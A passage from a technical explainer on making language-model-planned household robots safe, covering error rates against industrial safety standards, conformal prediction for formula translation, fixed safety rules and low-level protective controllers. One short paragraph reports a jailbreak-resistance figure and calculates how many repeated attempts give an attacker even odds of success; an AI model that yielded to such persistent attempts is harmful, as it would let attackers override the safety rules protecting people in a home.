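G(open(fridge) → F ¬open(fridge))

The robot satisfied the formula because F sets no deadline. Plain LTL can't express one, and someone would also have to decide how long the robot may take.

Timing causes another problem that a list of actions can't represent. In the same apartment, GPT-6 Astra monitored an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision alone took eight seconds, and the robot turned off the burner about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. Every precondition held and the robot carried out the right action, but the symbolic state had gone out of date while the model was deciding, because the plan's description of the world allowed for change only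 when the robot acted. These runs are few, and the team presents them as illustrations.

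## Judging whether a ten percent error rate is safe enough

The hypothetical household robot in the error budget fails about one task in ten. Translation alone may have a similar error rate, since Dantas and colleagues state that no study reports a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Whether a robot that errs this often is acceptable depends mainly on the consequences of its errors.

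### Three outcomes behind one number

Suppose three robots each carry out 90 of 100 kitchen instructions correctly, so all three have a success rate of 90%. The first leaves a pie on the wrong table ten times, which is a *harmless failure* because someone can easily move it. The second declines ten times, which is a *refusal*. The third puts a plastic tub on a hot burner ten times, which is a *dangerous act*.

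Most published figures are success rates or translation accuracies, and neither separates these outcomes. A success rate counts every missed goal the same, and it counts a dangerous act as a success if the robot reached the goal. Translation accuracy is the share of formulas with the right meaning, but a wrong formula can lead to any of the three outcomes. Safety rates come closer to separating them, but they usually count broken rules, so an open fridge door can count as much as a burning tub.

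Kim and colleagues accept task success or general robustness as evidence of safety only when a study ties it to a particular hazard. They count both damage to objects and states from which the robot can no longer complete the task as safety failures, so a broken plate would count even if nobody was near it. The same robot would look much safer under a definition that covered only injuries.

### Errors over many instructions

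If each instruction succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n instructions all succeed is qⁿ. The last column of the table covers an eight-hour day at 20 instructions an hour.

| Success per instruction | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row | 160 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 20.0% |
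| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 85.2% |

A robot that succeeds on 90% of instructions will complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. To complete ten in a row 95% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 99.5% of instructions.

A ten percent error rate matters most when the instructions belong to one job, such as cooking a meal, and an early mistake spoils the rest. If the instructions are separate errands, one in ten goes wrong and the person can ask again.

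Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time in half of all homes and 81% in the other half, where people phrase things in ways the translator misreads. The average is 90%, but the chance of ten successes in a row is 90% in the first group and 12% in the second. These average 51%, which looks better than the 35% for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time in every home, but is far from the rate in either group.

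### Converting errors into dangerous failures per hour

Safety engineers usually express the reliability of a protective system that has to work often or continuously as dangerous failures per hour. To compare a robot with their limits, let N be the number of instructions per hour, e the share that go wrong and d the share of those errors that are dangerous. The rate of dangerous failures is then

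N × e × d

If a robot receives 20 instructions an hour, gets 10% of them wrong, and 1% of those errors are dangerous, it will have 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 dangerous failures an hour, or one every 50 hours. That is 2,000 times a common limit for the least demanding safety functions, 10⁻⁵ an hour.

All three inputs are illustrative, and the dangerous share is the least certain, so the table varies it and keeps the other two fixed.

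| Share of errors that are dangerous | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Multiple of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 5 hours | 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50 hours | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 500 hours | 200 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 5,000 hours | 20 |
| 0.0005% | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | 1 |

At a 10% error rate, the robot would meet the limit only if no more than one error in 200,000 were dangerous. If the dangerous share stayed at 1%, the error rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one wrong instruction in 20,000. Halving the error rate to 5% would be a good result for a paper on translation, but the rate would still be 1,000 times too high.

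Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to what share of a robot's plans would be dangerous in an ordinary home. On SafeAgentBench, 9.8% of the plans from a model without safety rules contained a hazardous action, but the benchmark deliberately includes hazardous tasks.

The formula also leaves out dangerous acts that occur while the robot carries out an instruction successfully, like the robot that charred an egg while cooking it might have done with a pan of oil. If a share u of the successful instructions involve such an act, the full rate is

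N × [e × d + (1 − e) × u]

If u is 0.1%, the second term adds 0.018 an hour, nearly as much as the errors do. Eliminating every error would then lower the total only from 0.038 to 0.020, because the robot would complete more tasks, each with the same small risk.

### What the safety standards limit

The limit of 10⁻⁵ comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to *safety functions*, which bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cell. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), and an overview by Engineers Ireland, a professional body, lists the range of failure rates for each. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, uses five performance levels (PL), from a to e. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

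| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

Engineers choose the safety level after analysing the hazards, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's account of an early draft of IEC 61508. Under ISO 13849, the choice depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it.

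The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required PL d for safety functions unless a risk assessment justified a different level. It also required a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition spells out the requirements for individual functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, and sets looser requirements for small, slow robots that can exert little force. PL d remains a reasonable benchmark for a full-sized industrial arm. Its upper limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, and the illustrative rate of 0.02 is 20,000 times that. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots, so for them the comparison shows only what engineers expect of industrial robots.

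These limits don't apply to every task a robot does. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* defines the hourly rate as how often a safety-related system fails hazardously and can't perform its safety function. A dropped bracket doesn't count toward that rate, because the robot's emergency stop still works. The limits become relevant to a language model and its checker when nothing else would prevent a wrong instruction from causing an injury, because the two are then acting as a safety function.

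Even then, a low enough error rate would not by itself satisfy the standard. ABB, which makes industrial robots and control equipment, lists two further criteria in a brochure on IEC 61508: the system's architecture, including how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and how engineers designed and built it. The hourly limits in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related machinery standard, refer to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A model that takes "fridge" to mean the freezer has no broken part and may make the same mistake every time it receives the same sentence. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure and control it mainly through strict methods of design and testing. The factor of 2,000 therefore measures how far the error rate is from the limit, but can't show whether a robot would pass certification.

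At SIL 1, IEC 61508 allows a safety function a 1% to 10% chance of failing each time it is needed. That range applies only to functions needed less than once a year, according to a poster by the equipment maker PR electronics. The illustrative robot makes 0.02 dangerous errors an hour, or about 175 a year if it runs continuously. A checker that had to catch them would be needed far too often for the standard to allow a 10% failure rate.

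### How much testing a safety claim needs

A robot that completes 50 test runs without a dangerous act may still be quite dangerous. If it acted dangerously in 6% of runs on average, it would complete 50 clean runs slightly less than 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 6%. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

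The same rule applies to hours. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, a robot has to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night could finish the shorter test in 125 days, but the result would apply only to the software tested, in similar conditions. The software changes so quickly that newer models would come out before the test ended. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the company's analysis of its own index of robot-control systems, nine of the ten highest-ranked systems in November 2026 were less than three months old.

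Simulation is much faster, but its results depend on whether the simulator reproduces the events that hurt people. It also requires more trials than one might expect. The lunar robot control program of Huang and colleagues executed no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials, which rules out rates above 0.014% per trial at 95% confidence. If each trial stood for one instruction and the robot received 20 an hour, the program could still cause up to 0.0029 dangerous failures an hour, about 285 times the SIL 1 limit. The case for the program's safety therefore depends much more on its proof than on its trials.

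A proof can replace an enormous number of test runs, which is the best argument for symbolic checkers in safety-critical work. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical evidence and ordinary test results, and they find that formal support is weak for long tasks involving physical contact. A checker's proof doesn't cover the translator or the cameras, so testing those still requires the full sample sizes given above.

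### Success rates of current robots

The ten percent error rate in the calculation is lower than most general-purpose models now achieve when they control a robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised every task five times and kept its notes and code, then faced ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

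GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61% of episodes overall, but its results varied widely by task. It succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and navigating to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and across all the models only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. An average error rate would mislead anyone deciding which of these jobs to give the robot.

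Such scores are also a poor measure of danger because of how success is defined. In the plant-watering task, a robot can spill up to 20% of the water and still succeed. That may be a reasonable standard for watering plants, but water spilled on a power strip counts the same as water spilled on a tray.

Robots do best on narrow, repetitive work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot packing car parts with Mercedes-Benz. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), one model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bulk bins and placing them in containers in the order the line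 needed. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. If the 96% figure is accurate, the robot would place ten brackets in a row correctly 66% of the time. Most of the failures were probably harmless, since a misplaced bracket mainly causes a delay, but the success rate doesn't show how serious they were.

Google DeepMind also reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, attempts to persuade a system to ignore its safety rules. This figure is closer to a count of dangerous acts than a success rate is. But errors accumulate here too, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who made about 140 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

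Success rates also depend heavily on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a company test on a real two-armed robot, in which GPT-6 Astra picked the right object 90% of the time when it steered the arms from camera images. It succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test in which it chose among preset motions. If this result holds more widely, it would be a problem for symbolic checkers, because they can check a named preset motion but not a stream of small movements, which has no preconditions or effects to test.

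These rates are rising fast. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025 and measures the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Playground projects that, at the current pace, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, which would be remarkable progress but would still leave a ten percent error rate.

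### When a fallible planner is acceptable

People make mistakes at similar rates. HEART, a method that engineers have used since the 1980s to estimate human error, assigns a nominal error probability of 2% to routine, highly practised work and 9% to a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. By the formula above, a person who did 20 routine tasks an hour, with 1% of the errors dangerous, would cause 0.004 dangerous failures an hour, which is 400 times the SIL 1 limit. Factories still employ people, but their designers expect operators to make mistakes, so they install guards, interlocks and emergency stops, and the strict limits apply to those devices.

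On this view, a language model that plans a robot's actions replaces the operator, so holding it to the standard of an interlock is a mistake. This seems right wherever a separate protective system covers the hazard. If the planner causes 0.02 dangerous situations an hour and an independent system stops all but one in 2,000 of them, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ an hour. The planner then doesn't need to be more reliable, provided that its errors don't also disable the protection.

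The argument is weaker for hazards that depend on what an object is. Conventional protective systems respond to speed, force, position and distance. They can stop an arm before it hits someone, but they may not stop a robot from pouring drain cleaner into a drinking glass, because it can do so slowly, gently and well away from any person. A human operator would usually notice the label. People also catch many of their own errors partway through, which is one reason to expect a smaller share of those errors to cause harm. A robot following a wrong specification won't catch its error this way, because its actions pass every check it runs.

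The choice of task can therefore matter more than the error rate. When a robot sorts brackets inside a guarded cell, a wrong instruction has few ways to hurt anyone, and the share of dangerous errors could plausibly fall below the one in 200,000 that the calculation requires. Tidying books or folding towels is nearly as safe, since the owner can undo almost any mistake. A ten percent error rate in such work is a nuisance, and whether to accept it depends on cost. The same planner with access to a stove, medicines or cleaning chemicals would need either a far lower error rate or protection that can distinguish those objects.

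## Designs that reduce the remaining error

Translation causes nearly half of the failures in the household robot's error budget, and a sound checker enforces a wrong formula as strictly as a correct one. One remedy is to have the translator withhold formulas that are probably wrong. A language model can be very confident and still be mistaken, so designers first have to measure how its confidence relates to its errors.

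### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a rough confidence score into a guarantee about how often the answers are right. In its standard form, it produces a set of candidate answers:

1. Collect calibration examples, which are instructions paired with formulas that a person has confirmed to be right. Suppose there are 200.
2. Give each example a score for how unlikely the model found the right answer. If the model gave it in 7 of 10 tries, the score is 0.3.
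3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a threshold. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the 191st score, because 95% of 201 is 190.95.
4. For a new instruction, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The set will then contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. The 201 is the 200 examples plus the new instruction. If all 201 come from the same source, the new instruction's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and 191 of those places are at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the sets will then be large, and a robot needs a single formula.

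*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the set by building the formula one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator, such as U, or a fact, such as holding(pie). At each step, the system asks GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and keeps the answers that come up often enough. If only one is left, the system adds it to the formula. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, answers the same question, and the system keeps only the pieces in both models' sets. If that still leaves several, the user chooses one, or stops the translation if the right piece isn't among them. Each calibration example gets the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole formula.

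They calibrated the system on 200 delivery and transport instructions, then tested it on other instructions from the same collection and on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages or greeting people. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Correct | Formulas that needed the user | Needed the user, no second model | Correct on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 30 | 79.5 |
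| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 36 | 80.5 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 36.5 | 84.5 |

When the system took GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step, it got 87.4% of a similar sample right. At the 95% target the system never had to ask the user, so its higher accuracy there shows that the second model helped a great deal. Each row comes from ten rounds of 20 test instructions, so differences of about a point could be chance.

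The proof assumes that the user picks the right piece whenever it is on the list. But each piece is an operator or a fact partway through an LTL formula, and few home users could choose between them reliably.

### Declining to translate

A translator can also accept or decline each formula as a whole. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores each formula in two ways and averages the results. For the first score, GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well this matches the original instruction. The English for the strong version of the pie rule would include an extra requirement, that the fish must eventually reach the fridge, and a good judge should notice it. For the second score, the translator translates the instruction five times, and a program measures how many of the five formulas are logically equivalent.

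The system accepts formulas whose score is at or below a threshold. To set it, the designer chooses a target α, the largest acceptable chance that an instruction leads to a formula that is both accepted and wrong. If w of the n calibration examples are wrong and would pass, the threshold is the highest one for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and a target of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. The calculation adds 1 to the number of wrong formulas because the formula for the new instruction could also be wrong.

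The table shows the share of all instructions for which the system accepted a wrong formula. STL is similar to LTL but can express time limits, and the spatial formulas describe where objects are.

| Instructions | Wrong without selection | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, hardest level | 30.9% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 19.0% |
| STL, hardest level | 55.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% |
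| LTL, easiest level | 64.9% | declined all | declined all | 18.6% |

At the 10% target, the system declined about 23% of the hardest spatial instructions. For STL, with all three levels calibrated together, it declined 65.3%. For LTL, it declined everything because too many of even the best-scoring formulas were wrong.

The raw error rates are high partly because 114 of the benchmark's instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could match them all. The STL and LTL sentences use placeholders, so these tests don't measure how well a translator matches words to objects.

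The target limits errors as a share of all instructions, including declined ones, but the robot acts only on those accepted. If 10% of instructions lead to accepted wrong formulas and the system accepts 34.7%, then 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong. For the hardest spatial instructions, the figure is about 11%. A system that declines everything meets any target, so the target means little without the abstention rate.

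### Limits of the guarantee

Both guarantees are averages over instructions like the calibration examples. A household whose members phrase things unusually could get much worse results. In the tests on unfamiliar tasks, only 84.5% of formulas were correct even with the 99% target. The correct formula can also depend on who is speaking. In an example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, a robot is told to avoid one region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering a pass. The user could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot reaches the street. A system that follows the calibrator's reading will be wrong for a user who means the other one.

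Wang and colleagues tested a partial remedy, a filter that rejects instructions too unlike a reference set. They calibrated the system on one level of difficulty and tested it on another, with a target of 10% for the rate of accepted wrong formulas. Without the filter, the rate reached 15.1% in the worst of six combinations of difficulty levels. The filter lowered the rate in the other five combinations but did not change it in this one. In one combination, the system with the filter declined 39.5% of instructions.

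Two of the three combinations with matching levels also missed the target in this experiment, at 12.5% and 13.7%, although both levels had met it in the main tests. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and instructions. A robot normally has only one calibration set, and an unlucky set could keep the robot above the target for as long as that set is in use.

Very low error targets require many calibration examples. Even if no wrong formula passes during calibration, the smallest target the rule allows with n examples is 1/(n + 1). A target of 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 100,000 examples, and with fewer the system has to decline everything. If an expert needed five minutes to write or confirm each formula, the work would take more than 8,000 hours.

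This target applies per instruction, while safety standards set limits per hour. For the illustrative robot, the hourly limit of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to one wrong instruction in 20,000, so calibration would need about 20,000 examples. That number is more realistic, but the calibration would succeed only if no wrong formula among them scored low enough to pass. Conformal prediction is therefore useful for reducing a ten percent error rate to a few percent, but not for certifying that dangerous errors are extremely rare.

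### Asking a person to confirm

A person who can't read LTL may still notice a mistake if a program restates the formula in English. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system for mobile robots that includes this kind of dialogue. If a user asks the robot to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it, LIMP first lists the objects it has identified, including which whiteboard it means, and asks whether they are right. It then lists the subgoals in order, starting with being near the toy without having picked it up, and asks again. If the user corrects either list, the language model uses the correction to write a new formula.

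LIMP uses fixed phrases to turn the subgoals into English. The resulting sentences are stiff, but a language model could hide an error in the formula by describing what the user probably meant instead.

The list of steps can still leave out an important difference, because two different formulas may produce the same steps for a task. With the fish and the pie, the robot puts the fish away and then moves the pie under both the strong and weak rules, so a user would probably approve either. The robot's steps differ only when someone asks for a glass of water, so a better question would be, "If you ask only for water, should I put the fish away first?"

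There is little evidence about how often people catch wrong formulas. LIMP succeeded on 79% of instructions with complex spatial and temporal conditions, compared with 38% for each of two rival planners, but that test did not use the dialogue. Quartey and colleagues report that corrections through the dialogue produced more successful plans after few exchanges, but they don't report how often users approve a wrong formula. The best evidence so far comes from nl2spec, where users' clarifications nearly doubled accuracy on difficult sentences. People who have just confirmed dozens of correct restatements may also read the next one less carefully.

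Experts can read the formula itself, and Safety Chip kept robots safer with expert-checked formulas than with automatic ones. But the study treated the experts' formulas as correct, so it could not detect their mistakes. The aerospace requirement about GPS shows that a questionable "until" can remain even after several rounds of expert review. Experts are also too slow and expensive to review every request in a kitchen. They are more useful for reviewing standing rules, which the robot will enforce thousands of times.

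Asking people to confirm a restated instruction also can't correct their mistaken beliefs about the world. The farmer who asked for 300 feet of beans in a field shorter than that would have approved an accurate restatement.

### Comparing two translators

Comparing the outputs of two translators can reveal errors if the translators tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of instructions, and in 30% of those cases the other makes the same mistake. Then both produce the same wrong formula on 3% of instructions, and the comparison can't detect these errors. If the remaining errors never fall on the same instruction, the translators disagree on 14% of instructions and are both right on 83%. They therefore agree on 86% of instructions, and 3.5% of the formulas they agree on are wrong (3 in 86).

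A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent by converting them into automata. If they aren't, it can find a sequence of events that satisfies one and breaks the other, and the robot can ask the person about that case. The robot doesn't need to ask if the proposed plan satisfies both formulas, because the plan is then right as long as either formula is. For example, it can put the fish away and then move the pie without knowing whether the person meant the strong or the weak rule.

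The benefit depends almost entirely on the assumed 30%. If the figure were 80%, 8% of instructions would go wrong unnoticed, hardly better than with one translator. Running the same translator repeatedly isn't enough, because it makes some mistakes consistently. In the STL tests, 37.5% of the formulas were wrong even when GPT-5.2's repeated translations agreed. When they disagreed, 77.8% were wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning, even though agreement is weak evidence that the formula is right.

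ConformalNL2LTL's two models come from different companies, but they follow the same procedure with similar prompts. Translators that work in different ways should share fewer errors. One translator could break the sentence into a tree and apply fixed rules, as Req2LTL does, while the other writes code, as LTLCodeGen does. An ambiguous sentence could still mislead both.

### Checking a new formula against fixed safety rules

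Experts can write some rules before the robot receives any instructions, for example that a plastic tub must never be on a hot burner:

G ¬(hot(burner) ∧ on(tub, burner))

A program can then test whether every sequence of events that satisfies a new formula also satisfies the fixed rule. This is called a *language inclusion* check, because the "language" of a formula is the set of sequences it allows. If someone says "put the tub on the stove", the translator might write F on(tub, burner), which fails the check because it allows the robot to put the tub down while the burner is hot. The program returns such a sequence as a counterexample.

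*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) uses counterexamples to correct formulas. One language model explains the counterexample and suggests a change, another rewrites the formula, and the check runs again, up to 25 times. On 50 driving instructions written by GPT, 98% of the first formulas failed the check. After correction, which took about six rounds on average, none failed.

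The 0% violation rate covers only the 36 instructions for which the system produced a formula. It produced none for the other 14 because the software crashed, the system reached its limit on corrections, or no formula could satisfy both the instruction and the rule. The system outputs only formulas that pass the check against the rule, so none could violate it. The final formulas matched the meaning of the instructions in 88% of cases, and some of the mismatches were deliberate changes to comply with the rule.

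The experiment also used only one fixed rule, which covers turns, distances and arrival at the destination but not speed, traffic lights or other vehicles, so obeying it has little to do with driving safely. In the paper's worked example, the directions begin with going straight for 200 metres. The corrected formula requires the car either to do this eventually or never to do it. That condition is always true, so the formula passes the check but no longer enforces that step.

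The 98% failure rate is less alarming than it looks, because an instruction to fetch water doesn't mention tubs or burners, so its formula allows sequences in which the robot does something dangerous with them. A simpler fix is to join the fixed rule to every new formula with "and", as Safety Chip does with its rules. The combined formula always passes the inclusion check, even when it contradicts itself and so allows no sequences. A program therefore only has to test whether any sequence satisfies it. If none does, as with a request to heat the tub on the burner, the instruction conflicts with the rule and the robot should refuse.

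Fixed rules protect against some wrong translations as well as dangerous requests. If the translator confuses the tub with a saucepan, the rule still keeps the tub off the hot burner. But the formulas must use the same name for each object. If the rule refers to a "burner" and the robot's map contains a "hob", the rule restricts an object that the plan never touches. Li and colleagues use a language model to match the names, which can introduce new errors.

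### Finding out what the robot doesn't know

A correct formula doesn't help a robot that mistakes a bag of ice for the fish. The simplest remedy is to check again, preferably with a different kind of evidence. The recognition software may make the same mistake on a second photograph from the same angle, but the object's weight in the gripper is separate evidence. The household agent used this approach when it recorded a location only after several views or a successful interaction.

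The robot also has to decide which facts are worth checking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, start from what an instruction takes for granted. If someone says "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water" and points to an opaque cup, the person is assuming that there is water in it. Their system handles this in four steps:

1. A language model lists the assumptions behind the instruction and the evidence that would test each one.
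2. The robot gathers the evidence, for example by weighing the cup or reading a smart coaster.
3. The model revises its list and drops any suspected problem that the evidence doesn't support.
4. If an assumption is false or the robot can't verify it, the robot explains the problem, asks a question, suggests an alternative or refuses.

In the example, the robot finds that the cup is nearly empty and offers to add water or bring another drink. Three people judged what the robot should have done in 50 trials, five for each of ten situations. The system made the right decision about whether to step in before the first irreversible action in 86% of trials, compared with 42% for the language model alone. Without evidence from connected devices and other digital sources, it was right in 72%.

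The system made no mistakes in the tests of whether an object would fit into a cup or whether a container would leak. Its lowest scores, three out of five, were in two conflicts between people, such as a parent and child disagreeing about turning off the television. There were only ten situations, all built around a possible problem. A robot that stepped in every time would probably have scored well too, so the results are weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt people needlessly.

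It is safest to assume the worst about facts that remain unknown. PDDL does the opposite with the hot pan by default, because it treats a missing hot(pan) as false. The designer can avoid this by making confirmed-cool(pan) a precondition for touching the pan, so that a missing reading blocks the action.

Requiring a robot to confirm facts before it acts causes more interruptions. If a task depends on five facts and the robot can establish each one 98% of the time, independently, it will establish all five in about 90% of tasks. In the rest, it has to investigate, ask or give up. Designers can reduce these interruptions by requiring confirmation only for facts that affect safety or for actions that the robot can't undo. Confirmation doesn't help when a sensor gives a definite but wrong reading.

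### Protection that doesn't depend on the plan

Plan-level checks can't detect an arm that swings too fast or an elbow that hits someone. A separate controller can cap the speed of each joint, stop the arm when contact force exceeds a set value, or trigger a *protective stop* when a person comes too close. It can do this without receiving the instruction or the plan.

A *control barrier function* works more gradually. Let h be the distance between the gripper and a person, minus a required gap of half a metre. The controller allows h to shrink by no more than a fixed multiple of itself each second:

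dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ = 2 per second, the gripper can approach at 0.8 metres a second when h is 0.4 metres, but only 0.2 metres a second when h is 0.1 metres. At h = 0 it can't come any closer. Many times a second, the controller replaces the requested movement with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. As long as the controller can find and carry out such a movement, h never falls below zero. The guarantee depends on accurate measurements of distance and a good model of how the robot moves. If the person walks towards the robot, the robot may have to back away faster than its motors allow.

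Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a protective stop around two inexpensive computer boards. Each board processes camera images independently and estimates how far away people are. The distance must be at least

v × T + D

where v is the highest closing speed, T is the delay between capturing an image and sending the command, and D is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The robot stops if someone is closer than its preset safety distance, slows down if someone is in a surrounding warning zone, and otherwise runs at full speed. A language model helped to derive the rule from ISO 13849 during design, subject to engineers' checks, but it plays no part while the robot is running.

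The longest delay in 10,000 cycles was 57.66 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 2 metres a second, this adds less than 12 centimetres to the required distance. But 10,000 cycles at the average delay amount to only about six minutes of operation, so a longer delay could easily occur in a working day. Finding a true upper limit would require analysing the software and hardware.

The boards also monitor each other, so that if one fails, the other can still protect people. The system detected a hung processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in power in 38 milliseconds and a lost signal between the boards in 52 milliseconds. Detecting a camera fault took two seconds, because the designers chose a long delay to avoid false alarms. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers more than three metres in that time, so safety would depend on the other board. Restarting a board after a serious fault took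 about 40 seconds.

Huang and colleagues describe the prototype as a practical path towards PL d and don't claim certification. The tests measured delays and fault detection, but not how often the system overlooks a person. That figure is essential because the two boards have the same design. Duplicate hardware protects against a broken part, but if both boards run the same recognition model, both may miss a worker who is crouching behind a crate.

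The team also tried to detect unfamiliar objects and unusual behaviour, using a more powerful computer. The average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both are far too low for a safety function, so the robot with the drain cleaner still needs fixed rules and reliable recognition of the bottle.

### A layered design for the kitchen robot

The kitchen robot could combine these methods as follows:

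| Layer | Guarantee | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two different translators, with a conformal threshold | On average, at most a chosen share of instructions lead to an accepted wrong formula | New instructions resemble the calibration examples |
| Fixed safety rules joined to every formula | No accepted plan breaks a fixed rule in the checker's model | The rules cover the hazard and refer to the right objects |
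| Symbolic checker for the whole plan | The accepted plan satisfies the formula in the checker's model | The symbolic state and the action model are correct |
| Fresh measurements before irreversible actions | No such action starts while a required fact is unknown | Definite sensor readings are correct |
| Separate low-level controller | Speed, force and distance stay within set limits, whatever the plan | The controller's sensors, brakes and electronics work |

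Suppose someone gives the robot the fish-and-pie instruction. One translator writes the strong rule and the other writes the weak rule, but the proposed plan satisfies both, so the robot doesn't ask for clarification. Before picking up the pie, the robot checks the object in the fridge with its camera and compares the weight its gripper measured with that of a fish. If the object is a bag of ice instead, the automaton stays in Waiting and the checker blocks the robot from picking up the pie. If someone reaches into the fridge, the low-level controller slows the arm.

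The designer has to calibrate the threshold on the combined output of both translators, because a guarantee for either one alone doesn't hold for the pair. If either translator's model changes, the designer can reuse the calibration instructions and their correct formulas but has to run the instructions again to get new scores.

In the earlier calculation, a robot with a 10% error rate caused 0.02 dangerous failures an hour, and other protection had to stop all but one in 2,000 of them to reach 10⁻⁵ an hour. If the two translators leave 3% of instructions wrong and unnoticed, the rate falls to 0.006 an hour, and the other layers have to stop all but one in 600. This assumes that the errors the translators share are no more dangerous than the rest. The fixed rules and fresh measurements might stop that many for a hot burner. Neither would help with a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for, and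 the low-level controller would help only if the danger involved speed, force or distance.

The robot would also interrupt people fairly often. If it asked about every disagreement between the translators (14% of instructions) and every task with an unknown fact (10%), it would pause on about 22% of instructions, or four to five times an hour at 20 instructions an hour. Checking the plan against both formulas would avoid some of these questions, and the robot could find out some unknown facts by itself. It could also skip most confirmations when tidying books or folding towels and save its questions for tasks involving the stove, knives or chemicals.
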